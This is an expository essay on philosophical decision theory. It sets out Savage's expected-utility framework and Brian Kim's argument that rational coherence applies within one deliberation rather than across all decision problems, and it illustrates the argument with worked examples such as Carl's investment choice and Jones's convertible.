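# Constructive decision theory: rationality within one deliberation and rationality all things considered

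## Decision problems and the attitudes used to judge them

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what the agent ought to choose. It has roots in economics, statistics and philosophy, and its best-known rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, by the agent's own values. This rule rests on a requirement of coherence, that the beliefs, desires and preferences involved in a choice should fit together. It is less clear whether they must also fit together across separate decisions. Suppose a man prefers seafood to steak when he plans a holiday, but steak to seafood when he chooses lunch, even though each dish is equally good on both occasions. He may be irrational, or he may face two problems, each with its own standard. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Kim discusses a similar case and argues that the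 preferences it is rational to have may change from one decision to the next.

### States, consequences and acts

Decision problems are usually written in the form that the statistician Leonard Savage used in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The states in a problem are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility under consideration. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state count as the same act.

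Savage's example is an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states (good egg, rotten egg), and the consequences range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs wasted. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage says there are four states, one for each pairing of the egg's condition with an answer to that question. The same method works for any uncertainty about what an act would lead to, so the list of states can keep growing as questions are added.

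A *decision model* describes a decision problem by its states, consequences and acts. *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (Kim 2012) gives a small example. Carl has an inheritance that would pay for a snorkelling trip to the Maldives but not for an expedition to Mount Everest. A friend offers him an investment. If it works, he can afford Everest, and if it fails, he stays at home.

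| | Investment works | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invest the money | Trip to Everest | No trip |
| Go to the Maldives | Trip to the Maldives | Trip to the Maldives |

To rank the two acts Carl needs a degree of belief in each state, which the theory represents as a probability $P(s)$, and a strength of desire for each consequence, which it represents as a utility $V(c)$. The expected utility of an act $f$ is the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

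$$U(f)=\sum_{s\in S}P(s)\,V(f(s))$$

Suppose Carl thinks the investment has a 0.7 chance of working, and assigns a utility of 10 to Everest, 6 to the Maldives and 0 to staying at home. Investing then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The Maldives trip has 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6, so he should invest. At a probability of 0.6 the two acts would tie. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the differences in utility between consequences are meaningful. If Carl doubles every utility and adds 5, the acts score 19 and 17 and their order stays the same.

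### What a representation theorem shows

Few people could report such numbers about themselves. Decision theorists justify the numbers by deriving them from something more familiar, the person's preferences between acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how preferences can reveal beliefs. Someone chooses between two bets, one that wins a prize if a coin lands heads and one that wins the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers the bet on heads, and does not care about the coin for its own sake, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

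A representation theorem extends this idea to a whole ranking of acts. Savage stated seven axioms, or conditions on preference, and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks acts as an expected utility maximizer would, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Kim takes the two functions to measure real beliefs and desires, whereas some economists treat them as shorthand for preferences. This difference matters here because much of the dispute is about where those beliefs and desires come from.

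This report later uses three conditions on how a person ranks acts. The ranking is *complete* if, for any two acts, the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. It is *transitive* if, whenever the person ranks f at least as high as g and g at least as high as h, they also rank f at least as high as h. Savage's first axiom combines these two conditions. His second, *independence*, formalizes what he called the sure-thing principle. He introduces the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy without waiting to find out who wins.

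If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. For example, Carl is comparing two gambles on an investment. If the investment works, one sends him to Everest and the other to the Maldives. If it fails, he stays at home either way. If he prefers the Everest gamble, he must still prefer it when both gambles instead send him to the Maldives if the investment fails.

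The axioms apply to the second of those gambles even though nobody has offered it to Carl, because they cover every function from states to consequences. Two states and three consequences make nine such functions, or acts, and Carl can perform two of them. (Savage's full theorem needs a far richer set of acts; one of his more technical axioms rules out any model with finitely many states.) Even within a single model, then, coherence constrains preferences between imaginary acts as well as the choice the person has to make.

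Independence is also the most disputed of the three conditions. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries with a hundred tickets. In the first, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, the 66 tickets pay nothing in either lottery, and many of the same people prefer 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500 to 34 chances in a hundred of $2,400. The two choices differ only in what the 66 shared tickets pay, so this pair of preferences violates independence. Each preference is coherent on its own, but the two conflict when one model includes all four lotteries under a single ranking.

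### Coherence of what?

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Decision theorists usually explain it as coherence among preferences. A person whose preferences cohere acts as her own beliefs and desires recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a minimal account of rationality, since it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The entry also leaves open whether every way of having consistent attitudes amounts to preferring the means to one's ends.

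Savage compared his axioms with the rules of logic and wanted them mainly to "police my own decisions for consistency". When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not refute someone who felt no such discomfort.

Judging whether preferences are consistent requires deciding which choices to judge together, and the formal theory doesn't settle this. The axioms govern preferences between acts, which are functions from states to consequences, but they don't fix what the states and consequences are. Kim remarks that, as far as the mathematics goes, the states might be trees in a forest. If we apply the axioms to the holiday and the lunch separately, the man with the two menus satisfies them both times. If we put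 both choices into one model, in which "excellent seafood" and "excellent steak" are the same two consequences wherever they appear, he violates the axioms because he ranks seafood both above and below steak. His preferences are the same in both tests, so the results differ only because of what the model includes.

One might defend the man by treating seafood on holiday and seafood at lunch as different consequences. The philosopher John Broome defends a similar principle, that the description of an option should include any change the setting makes to how the agent sees it. This is sensible when the setting adds something the man cares about. But if a difference of occasion alone were enough, preferences on different occasions could never conflict, and requiring coherence across occasions would rule nothing out. Kim avoids the problem by stipulating that the options are otherwise identical.

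### Deliberative judgments and background attitudes

According to Kim, it seems natural to test the man's preferences together because of an assumption that decision theorists rarely state. He introduces two terms to make it explicit. *Deliberative judgments* are the beliefs about states and desires about consequences that an agent uses in one decision problem, such as wanting health more than comfort when choosing between holidays. Together with the preferences they produce, they make up the agent's *standard of evaluation* for that problem. *Background attitudes* are beliefs, desires and values that stay fairly stable from one problem to the next, such as wanting health more than comfort with no particular choice in view.

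The unstated assumption is that deliberative judgments simply express background attitudes. This seems harmless, since someone who believes, while deciding what to wear, that it will rain surely just believes that it will rain. If the assumption holds generally, requiring deliberative judgments to be coherent also requires background attitudes to be coherent, and the requirement applies across all decision problems. The man's rankings for his holiday menu and his lunch would then express the same desires, and because the rankings are opposite, those desires would be incoherent.

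Kim finds it surprising that such a broad norm rests on an empirical claim, and he thinks the claim is false. Psychologists have found that people often reverse their preference between two options when an experimenter elicits it differently. On his account, the background attitudes are real, but deliberative judgments also depend on features of the deliberation. He compares this to the sentence "John is here", which always has the same meaning, although what a speaker asserts with it also depends on where the speaker is. Similarly, a person may always care about both cost and speed but judge today's lunch by speed alone. If so, two of that person's deliberative judgments can differ without any incoherence in the attitudes behind them. This leaves open whether the person should have judged the lunch by speed alone.

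### Three readings of the theory's scope

Kim distinguishes three ways to understand what the axioms govern and names them after imaginary defenders. The defenders are all "Bayesians", meaning that they represent rational beliefs by probabilities and rational choice by expected utility.

The *Practical Bayesian* takes the decision model as given. A person is rational within that model if one probability function and one utility function represent her beliefs and desires there. The theory covers only this kind of rationality.

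For the *Comprehensive Bayesian*, a single pair of functions must represent the person's beliefs and desires across every possible decision model. By this standard of global coherence, the man with the two menus is irrational.

The *Local Constructive Bayesian*, Kim's own position, requires coherence only within one decision problem. The agent must also be able to justify how she built the model and the judgments she uses in it, and those judgments must remain stable if she describes the problem in more detail. The man may meet these requirements in two decision problems even if his preferences in them are opposite.

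Kim calls the theory that results from this last reading "constructive decision theory". Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) use the same name independently in *Constructive Decision Theory*, which starts from choices as people describe them, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and derives the states and outcomes from preferences among those descriptions.

The Practical Bayesian's reading is the most modest of the three, and it is enough for many purposes. In a casino or a laboratory, somebody else supplies the model and the gambler only has to judge the bets, but Carl has to supply his own model. Suppose he adds to his table the question of whether he would reach the summit, and realizes that turning back below it would spoil the trip. His utility for going to Everest drops from 10 to 8, while his other utilities and his probabilities stay the same. Investing is then worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, less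 than the 6 of the Maldives, so he now prefers the Maldives. A different act is best in each model. The Practical Bayesian can certify that both models are coherent, but cannot say which one Carl should use.

Kim objects that this leaves the account incomplete, though a defender could reply that logic doesn't determine anyone's premises either. Savage might have had some sympathy with the reply. He doubted that there were sharp general principles for selecting a "small world", his name for a simplified model in which the theory can be applied, and thought the selection was largely a matter of judgment and experience. Kim grants that there may be no recipe, but asks what would *justify* an agent in treating a model as good enough. This seems a fair question for a theory of rational choice, since people have better and worse reasons for leaving things out, and what they leave out can determine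 which act comes out best. The Practical Bayesian handles the seafood and steak example no better, because the Practical Bayesian has no view on whether judgments made in one model should agree with judgments made in another.

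## One standard for every possible decision problem

The Comprehensive Bayesian holds that the man with the two menus is irrational because his rankings conflict. This verdict starts from what Kim calls Deliberative Coherence, the modest demand that the beliefs and desires an agent uses in a decision problem should give her coherent preferences for that problem. According to Kim, decision theorists typically add two theses to this demand.

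COMPLETE is the thesis that an agent is instrumentally rational if and only if she satisfies Deliberative Coherence, so she needs only preferences that fit together. Philosophers trace this view to David Hume, who thought that no preference is irrational by itself. Allais, whose lotteries challenge independence, held a similar view and called ends "completely arbitrary".

EXTENDED is the thesis that Deliberative Coherence also governs an agent's background attitudes. A person can hold either EXTENDED or COMPLETE without the other. Someone might accept COMPLETE but think that rationality only ever concerns one problem at a time, and someone else might accept EXTENDED but think that a rational person must also have sensible ends. The standard account, as Kim describes it, combines the two theses.

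He rejects both. His case against COMPLETE rests on evidence that people often form their preferences while they deliberate. If they do, a theory of rationality ought to cover how they should form preferences, as well as whether those preferences are coherent. His case against EXTENDED is more surprising, because much of it is not about how people actually choose.

### From a donkey to everything

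The usual support for EXTENDED is the assumption that deliberative judgments simply express background attitudes. Kim looks for a principle that could support it even if that assumption is false. The best candidate he finds is Global Coherence, which requires an agent's preferences to be coherent with one another across all decision problems. It applies to preferences held at the same time, so people can still change their minds. A man who loved steak in his twenties and prefers seafood in his forties doesn't violate it, but the man with the two menus does, because he holds both rankings at once.

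A standard for every possible decision problem must cover problems that the agent will never face. Kim's example is owning a donkey that wears a blue hat. Nobody has much reason to think about this, but somebody could run a lottery with such a donkey as the prize, and then anyone considering a ticket would need to know how much they wanted it. Any other consequence could also be a prize, and any fact about the world could decide who wins. An agent with one set of preferences for every problem must therefore have considered all these consequences and facts. Under this standard, which Kim calls all-things-considered rationality, a person is rational if and only if she has a coherent set of preferences determined by her beliefs and desires about every possible state and consequence.

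She would need a complete model, Savage's "grand world". A complete state settles every question she could ask about the world, however trivial, such as which lakes have corn growing beside them and where each particle is. A complete consequence settles every question she could ask about what may happen to her. A complete act assigns one of these consequences to each state, so choosing between complete acts amounts to choosing a strategy for a whole life.

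The donkey example supports the complete model less well than it seems to. The lottery shows that each consequence matters in some decision problem, but not that there is a single problem in which they all matter at once. A person deciding whether to buy a ticket needs some attitude to owning the donkey, but she can have one without deciding what she thinks about corn.

A defender of the step could point out that prizes can be combined. A lottery might offer the donkey together with a new job, and perhaps a long commute too, and how much somebody wants the package may not follow from how much they want each part. There is no obvious limit to the length of the package. Ten yes-or-no questions about the world give up to 1,024 states, each a string of ten answers, and a hundred questions give up to about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The descriptions would stop growing only at a complete state, which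 answers every question, but Kim mentions in his dissertation that complete descriptions may not exist, since a richer language might always raise new questions. A standard for every problem must at least handle descriptions of any length. Whether the agent must already have preferences about all of them depends on what we mean by calling her coherent.

### The case for a single standard

Kim presents the view sympathetically before he attacks it. Decision problems may all be parts of one problem, how to live, and look separate because people describe them narrowly. Money spent on a holiday is not available for lunches, and years of lunches affect what sort of holiday a person can enjoy. If someone evaluated whole lives coherently, her preferences in the smaller problems would have to agree with one another. In the preface to his dissertation, Kim suggests that she might do this by judging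 each act by how close it brings her to a "personal utopia", her coherent idea of the best way the world could be.

People seldom tie attitudes to a particular choice when they talk about them, and this also favors a single standard. If Ann ranked health first when she booked a hotel and comfort first when she bought a mattress, a friend might ask which she really cared about more. Unless she could point to some difference between the two purchases, the question would seem a fair criticism.

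Another worry is that, without such a standard, people could avoid incoherence by dividing up their decision problems. Suppose someone prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London. These preferences are incoherent within a single decision problem. But if she treats each pair of cities as a separate problem, her preference in each one is coherent. Someone who demands coherence only within a problem needs to explain why people may not divide their problems this way whenever it suits them.

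It is harder to say who holds the view at full strength. Kim lists several philosophers who "either endorse or appeal to" an all-things-considered notion of rationality, including Ralph Wedgwood, Allan Gibbard and John Broome. Kim thinks Wedgwood takes EXTENDED for granted when he writes that "instrumental irrationality crucially consists in this combination of mental states", because the remark doesn't refer to any particular deliberation. But one can believe that two mental states clash wherever they occur without believing that everybody ought to have a mental state about donkeys.

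The philosopher Daniel Hausman comes closer. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), as Kim summarizes it, Hausman argues that the preferences in formal economic models are best understood as stable "total comparative evaluations", which compare options taking everything into account. He also notes that the preferences people reveal in their choices typically depend on context. A theorist might keep the total evaluations and explain choice in some other way, or keep preference tied to choice and stop treating it as total, as Kim does. But Hausman's claim is about what economists mean by preference, so one could accept it and still see nothing irrational in a person who has no total evaluation of some option.

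Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who developed an alternative to Savage's theory, is a doubtful example of someone who holds the comprehensive view. Kim cites him as an advocate of a version of it because he wrote that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Kim takes this to mean that beliefs should be probabilities and only probabilities, which leaves open how many things a person should have beliefs about. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls a complete ranking of the propositions in a rich language "humanly unattainable" and people's actual rankings "fragmentary".

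Still, completeness is part of the orthodox theory, regardless of who defends it for every conceivable prospect. Savage's first axiom requires it within a model. Bales, Cohen and Handfield write in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that standard treatments count anyone with incomplete preferences as irrational, even though such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life.

### Descriptions nobody can grasp

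Kim objects that all-things-considered rationality breaks the maxim that "ought" implies "can", and does so "in a particularly heinous way". Kim's dissertation sets out the argument in steps:

1. Human beings cannot grasp complete descriptions of the world or of what may happen to them.
2. If a person cannot grasp the descriptions in a decision model, she has no attitudes to the states, consequences and acts in it.
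3. The demand for coherence applies if and only if there are attitudes for her to make coherent.
4. So the demand for coherence never applies to human beings in a complete model.

The limit in step 1 applies even to Kim's ideally rational agent, who has unlimited memory, computing power and time. She could store a complete description, but she couldn't tell it apart from other descriptions of the same length, or discover by reflection how strongly she believed it or wanted it to be true. Kim keeps this limit in his idealization because he wants the theory to apply to human beings.

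Kim explains steps 2 and 3 with an analogy. He imagines asking someone to rank a set of alarms, all too high-pitched for humans to hear, by how startling dogs would find them, and insisting that the ranking be transitive. The person could write down an order, but it would express no opinion, and it would be silly to criticize it for being intransitive.

The analogy also suggests a weakness in step 2, because people can have opinions about sounds they can't hear. If someone told the listener that two alarms were identical except that one was much louder, she could sensibly judge that the louder one would startle dogs more. Similarly, if two complete consequences differed only in that one included a headache next Tuesday, most people would prefer the other, and they would only have to grasp the difference. Kim himself relies on such preferences, which hold when "every other detail" is the same,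 to explain what it is to value something. Step 2 is therefore too strong as it stands. But two complete consequences picked at random differ in countless ways, some better and some worse, and a preference about headaches doesn't settle which to prefer. A weaker version of the step therefore survives, on which people have no attitudes about most pairs.

Kim distinguishes this problem from that of a task that takes too much calculation. In chess, a best strategy exists because the rules determine who wins, and a known procedure would find it if anyone could run the procedure to the end. The player just doesn't know the strategy. An agent with a complete model has a different problem, which Kim calls "ontological". Her own attitudes are supposed to supply the standard of better and worse, but she has none, so there is no standard for her to be ignorant of. He says she can outsource calculations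 to a machine but not her opinions. Other critics do appeal to limits on calculation, such as the philosopher John Pollock, who argues that it is computationally impossible for agents to base their values on preferences, as most philosophers suppose they do. More computing power would help with an obstacle like that, but not with the one Kim describes.

Some readers will resist step 3 and say that a norm keeps its authority even when nobody is in a position to follow it. Kim offers them the weaker conclusion that even if the demand for coherence keeps its force in complete models, it prescribes nothing there. Transitivity, for example, constrains a person only if she has at least two preferences, and she has no preferences about complete acts. Similarly, a law against overtaking on bridges can be in force in a town without bridges, but no driver there will obey it or break it.

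Completeness is an exception, because a person with no preferences about complete acts does violate it. Kim argues in a footnote that the usual reason for requiring complete preferences doesn't hold in this case. The usual reason is that someone who has reflected on everything relevant is protected from arbitrary judgments, but with complete descriptions, any ranking she gave would itself be arbitrary.

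This seems right, and others have reached a similar view without Kim's argument. Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, writes that it is "surely not required of us" to have opinions about everything. He thinks Bayesian decision theory is essentially correct for agents in "opinionated equilibrium", who have reached a judgment on every relevant matter and thought through what their judgments imply. When people can't reach the judgments the theory requires, he considers it "not false, but inapplicable". It is harder to say whether someone who gives up completeness must also give up the demand for coherence across problems.

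### Preferences without judgments

Step 2 assumes that a person who has made no judgment about two things has no preference between them. This assumption is natural if to prefer one thing to another is to judge it more desirable. On a rival view, a person's preferences depend on what her own reasons support, whether or not she has weighed them.

Suppose Maya is choosing between two flats and cares only about the rent and the walk to work. One flat is both cheaper and nearer, but she hasn't compared them yet. Given what she cares about, she already has every reason to take it. If she misreads her notes and judges the other flat better, her mistake gives her no new reason to take that one. A supporter of the rival view would say that she preferred the cheaper, nearer flat all along. Maya could work out the answer from attitudes she already has, so the argument doesn't rely on facts hidden from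 her.

If preferences can exist before anyone makes a judgment, perhaps they can also exist for complete consequences. Suppose someone cares only about her yearly income and her free weekends, and always treats one free weekend as worth $300. A year with $60,000 and 10 free weekends scores 60,000 + 10 × 300 = 63,000. A year with $52,000 and 40 free weekends scores 64,000, so she prefers it. The same rule would rank complete descriptions of the two years, because nothing else in them matters to her. A machine could read the descriptions and find the four numbers. Like the chess player, she would have a standard and lack only the ability to do the work of applying it.

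Kim doesn't discuss this reply, but his theory suggests an answer. He argues that valuing both wealth and leisure doesn't settle whether to prefer a life with more wealth or one with more leisure. How a person trades them off depends on the goal she adopts for a particular deliberation. At an exchange rate of $200 a weekend, the two years score 62,000 and 60,000, and the preference reverses. If she has no exchange rate except the one she adopts for a particular problem, her reasons don't rank the two years, and there is no hidden preference to discover.

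Supporters of the rival view can accept this and say that her preferences are incomplete wherever her reasons leave the matter open. The disagreement is then about how often that happens. The reply shows that Kim's argument depends both on the shortness of human thoughts and on his claim that people have no fixed way of combining what they value. That second claim is psychological, and it may be false of people with very rigid priorities.

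### Coherence as extendibility

Jeffrey's own account of coherence supplies another reply, which grants that people's attitudes will always have gaps. He starts from a fact about ordinary logic. An assignment of "true" and "false" to some sentences is consistent exactly when it is possible to extend it, without contradiction, to every sentence of the language. Nobody has an opinion about every sentence. The full assignment is a device for testing the opinions that a person does have. He takes the corresponding fact about probability from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti: degrees of belief in some sentences are coherent exactly when it is possible to extend them to a probability function on every sentence. (Coherent here means that no one could offer the person a set of bets that she thinks fair and that would lose her money whatever happened.)

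Jeffrey illustrates this with someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8. She has no opinion about whether both are true, and Jeffrey says that coherence doesn't commit her to any particular one. It does set limits:

$$P(A)+P(B)-1\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\{P(A),P(B)\}$$

B is false with a probability of only 0.2, so at least 0.1 of the 0.3 that she gives to A must fall where B is true. The probability that both are true therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If she finds out that A and B can't both be true, that probability is 0, which is below the minimum of 0.1, and she has to change at least one of her original numbers. So she can fail the test even though her opinions are incomplete.

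Preferences can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against one in music. She prefers law with a small bonus to law without it, but the bonus doesn't help her decide between law and music. If she were indifferent between the two careers, the bonus would make her prefer law, so she isn't indifferent. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto 2017) studies the set of all coherent completions of a ranking with this "mildly sweetened" structure. There are five in this case, because music can rank above both versions of law, below both, between them, or level with either one. All five rank law with the bonus above law without it. They differ in where they place music, and nothing in her preferences favors one over the others. An encyclopedia entry, *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, reports that Jeffrey wanted to represent such a person by a set of probability and utility functions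 and thought the unique functions of other theories spurious.

This allows a more modest reading of Global Coherence. An agent satisfies it if at least one complete and coherent ranking contains all the preferences she has. She needs no attitude to donkeys in hats and never has to grasp a complete description of anything. The man with the two menus still fails, since no ranking can put excellent seafood both above and below excellent steak. Bradley intends to base his own theory for limited agents on "coherently extendable preferences". The reply seriously weakens Kim's argument, because it keeps the verdict that the Comprehensive Bayesian wanted and drops the requirement that Kim showed to be impossible to meet.

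The objection that nobody could carry out the test raises a problem of calculation, like the one in chess, and Kim can't use it without giving up the contrast on which his own argument depends. Some epistemologists do conclude from this problem that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation that 140 logically independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> items to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry describes these items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2<sup>140</sup>, the number of ways to assign "true" or "false" to 140 sentences.)

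The man could better answer that the test checks whether a single ranking could contain a given collection of preferences, but not which preferences belong in the collection. If his judgments about his holiday and his lunch each hold only relative to what he wanted from that holiday or that lunch, they don't contradict each other, just as "John is here" said in London doesn't contradict "John is not here" said in Paris. Jeffrey regards the probability calculus as a logic, which helps people spot inconsistencies but "does not tell us how to make up our minds". It also doesn't determine whether two judgments are about the same question.

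Kim's answer saves his position but weakens the argument about complete descriptions. If the man's two judgments express one standing desire, they are incoherent, and the limits of human thought don't excuse him. If they depend on separate deliberations, both may be acceptable, even for a creature that could grasp complete descriptions. The verdict therefore depends on the psychological assumption that Global Coherence was supposed to replace.

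### An ideal out of reach

A defender of all-things-considered rationality might also say that it was only meant as an ideal. We don't expect a person's beliefs to all be consistent, but we do expect her to do something about a contradiction when someone points it out. Kim himself calls Savage's theory a "regulative ideal", and cites the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who holds that a person doesn't have to satisfy the ideal but does have to acknowledge that her opinions are "open to legitimate criticism" insofar as they violate it.

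Kim replies by asking in what sense a person does better when she takes more into account. The only justification he can find is that she comes closer to being all-things-considered rational, a notion he has already argued is not viable for human beings. He raises similar questions about the suggestion that people should simply be as coherent as they can, asking what they achieve by being coherent across more and more problems, and whether it is greater rationality or some other virtue.

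This argument works well against the ideal of having a view on everything. A person who spent a year forming firm preferences about donkeys in different hats would be no more rational afterwards. It works less well against the ideal of removing conflicts. If the man with the two menus notices that he ranks the same dishes in opposite orders and settles on one ranking, he has one fewer conflict, and we can see this without comparing him to someone with a complete ranking.

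A person who removes the conflicts between his decisions isn't necessarily better off. He could remove them all by becoming indifferent to everything, and few people would call that an improvement. To show that a conflict between two decisions is a fault, a defender of the ideal has to point to a harm it causes, such as a series of trades that leaves the person poorer. Kim doesn't rule this out. He rejects a fixed demand for coherence across all problems but leaves open whether it is reasonable to demand it across some of them. He suspects that the answer depends on how the problems are related. A holiday and a lunch may have little to do with each other, but it is harder to excuse a person who ranks the same two job offers differently in the morning and the afternoon.

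## Whether a smaller model can hold everything relevant

Savage did not expect anybody to use a grand world. He contrasted two proverbs about decisions. "Look before you leap" recommends choosing a whole policy in advance, with a response to everything that might happen, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" recommends leaving later choices until they arise. His theory follows the first, turning a chain of decisions into a single choice between plans. If his cook wonders what to do about breakfast should the sixth egg ruin the other five, Savage replaces the act of breaking it into the bowl with several longer acts, one of which ends "and in case of disaster have toast".

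Taken to its limit, "look before you leap" would have a person choose one policy now for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human could do anything like it. He added that we can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way, however narrowly we define the problem. He therefore also accepted "cross that bridge when you come to it", which people do by "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that they can look before they leap within it.

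The Comprehensive Bayesian can use small worlds to avoid relying on descriptions that nobody can grasp. Suppose a small model already contains everything that bears on Carl's choice between the investment and the Maldives. Then his preferences would stay the same however much detail he added, all the way up to the complete model. He would therefore have preferences about some complete acts without having to grasp any of them. Kim calls this the "piecemeal strategy", and it works only if such a small model exists.

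### When a small world agrees with a larger one

Savage imagines a man named Jones who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. All three options are gambles, though they look like certain outcomes. The convertible is fragile, and it will make up for this only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes to take somewhere warm. If someone in his family fell ill, he might wish he had kept the money, and if prices rose sharply, he would be glad he had spent it. Savage concludes that a consequence, in the strict sense of a sure experience, is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

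He therefore defines a small world in terms of the grand world. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, which decision theorists call an *event*. Each small-world consequence, such as owning the convertible, is a grand-world act. Jones ranks small-world acts exactly as he ranks the grand-world acts they stand for.

If this ranking satisfies all seven axioms, it yields a probability function and a utility function for the small world, which Savage then calls a *pseudo-microcosm*. He calls it a *microcosm* if both functions also agree with those of the grand world. He proved that the utilities always agree but the probabilities may not.

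His own example is a square cut into vertical lines, but Jones's case can illustrate the same point with invented numbers. Suppose Jones has a ticket that wins him either the convertible or nothing, depending on this summer's weather or the spin of a fair wheel. He thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely. The convertible is worth 9 to him in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, so it is worth 6 on average, and winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A ticket that wins it if the wheel stops on a marked three quarters of its rim is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

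Jones is indifferent between these tickets. In a small world where the prize is simply "the convertible", with a single utility, his indifference implies that he gives a sunny summer a probability of 0.75. In the larger world he gives it 0.5. Savage's formula explains the gap. For a better prize *h* and a worse prize *g*, the small-world probability of an event *B* is

$$Q(B)=\frac{P(B)\,E(h-g\mid B)}{E(h-g)}$$

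Here *P* is the grand-world probability, *E* is the average value in the grand world, and *E*( · | *B*) is the average within *B*. For a sunny summer this gives 0.5 × 9 / 6 = 0.75. The two probabilities match only if the difference in value between the prizes is the same, on average, whether or not the event happens. This is true of the wheel but not of the weather. Jones couldn't discover the problem by checking his ranking of the tickets, because the ranking is coherent.

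Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way. He felt sure, for example, that the numbers drawn in an ordinary lottery do not affect how much a person values a car. But he wrote that the condition on the prizes "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously", and he considered this a "ground for caution".

Savage did find some comfort in the fact that bets for just two prizes would reveal the right probabilities, if each prize had the same value in every grand-world state and one was better than the other. His own system assumes that every consequence has a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu proved in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that two constant acts, one preferred to the other, are enough if the theory assigns utilities only to finite gambles. This makes the theory much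 less demanding, but it doesn't remove Savage's worry. "The convertible, whatever happens" is a constant act in Jones's small world and a gamble in the larger one, so one would still need some way to know that the two prizes were really constant.

### Adding detail to Carl's choice

Savage copied preferences from the grand world into the small one, so the two sets of preferences agreed by definition and only the probabilities could differ. Kim's agent has no grand-world preferences to copy. She starts with a small model and adds questions to it, and her preferences may change as well as her probabilities and utilities.

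A *refinement* is a more detailed model, which Kim defines with a map *R* from the old model to the new one. *R* turns each old state into a set of new states, and each new state belongs to exactly one of these sets. It turns each old consequence into an act in the new model. Suppose Carl asks whether he would reach the summit of Everest, and assumes he would do so only in good weather. The old state "investment works" becomes two new states, one with good weather and one with bad. The old consequence "trip to Everest" becomes an act that leads to the summit in good weather but not in bad.

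Every old act *f* therefore has a counterpart *R(f)*. To work out what *R(f)* yields in a new state *s′*, Carl finds the old state *s* that *s′* came from, looks up the old consequence *f(s)*, and checks what it leads to in *s′*. Investing, for example, now leads to the summit if the investment works and the weather is good. Kim considers only *faithful* refinements, which describe the problem as the agent would redescribe it after asking the new question.

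A model has *weak refinement stability* if, for every faithful refinement and every pair of acts in the model,

$$f\succ g\quad\text{if and only if}\quad R(f)\succ R(g)$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". *Strong refinement stability* also requires the probabilities and utilities to stay the same:

$$P(s)=P'(R(s)),\qquad V(c)=\sum_{s'\in S'}P'(s')\,V'\big([R(c)](s')\big)$$

The primes mark the new model. The first equation sets the probability of an old state equal to that of the set of new states that replaces it. The second sets the utility of an old consequence equal to the expected utility of the act that replaces it.

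Kim gives Carl no numbers, so these are illustrative and differ slightly from the earlier ones. Staying at home is worth 0, the Maldives 5 and Everest 10, and the investment has a 0.6 chance of working. Investing scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, which beats the Maldives. Carl then thinks about the summit. He gives good weather a probability of 0.5, whether or not the investment works, and still values a trip that reaches the summit at 10. The result depends on how he values a trip that doesn't:

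| Carl's model | Utility of going to Everest | Investing | Maldives | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 10 | 6 | 5 | Invest |
| Summit 10, no summit 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 5 | Maldives |
| Summit 10, no summit 8 | 9 | 5.4 | 5 | Invest |

If missing the summit is worth only 2, the simple model is not even weakly stable. If it is worth 8, Carl still invests, and all nine acts that the simple model allows stay in the same order. But the utility of Everest has dropped from 10 to 9 while the utilities of the other two outcomes have not changed, so the model is not strongly stable.

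This drop would matter in a richer model. Suppose Carl could also spin a wheel that gave him a 0.53 chance of Everest and otherwise left him at home. He would prefer the wheel to the Maldives if Everest were worth 10 (5.3 against 5), but not if it were worth 9 (4.77 against 5). In a model rich enough for Savage's theorem, any real change in the utilities reverses some preference, so weak stability rules out such changes. But it still allows the probabilities to change. Jones ranks his tickets in the same order in both worlds, though his probability of a sunny summer is 0.75 in one and 0.5 in the other.

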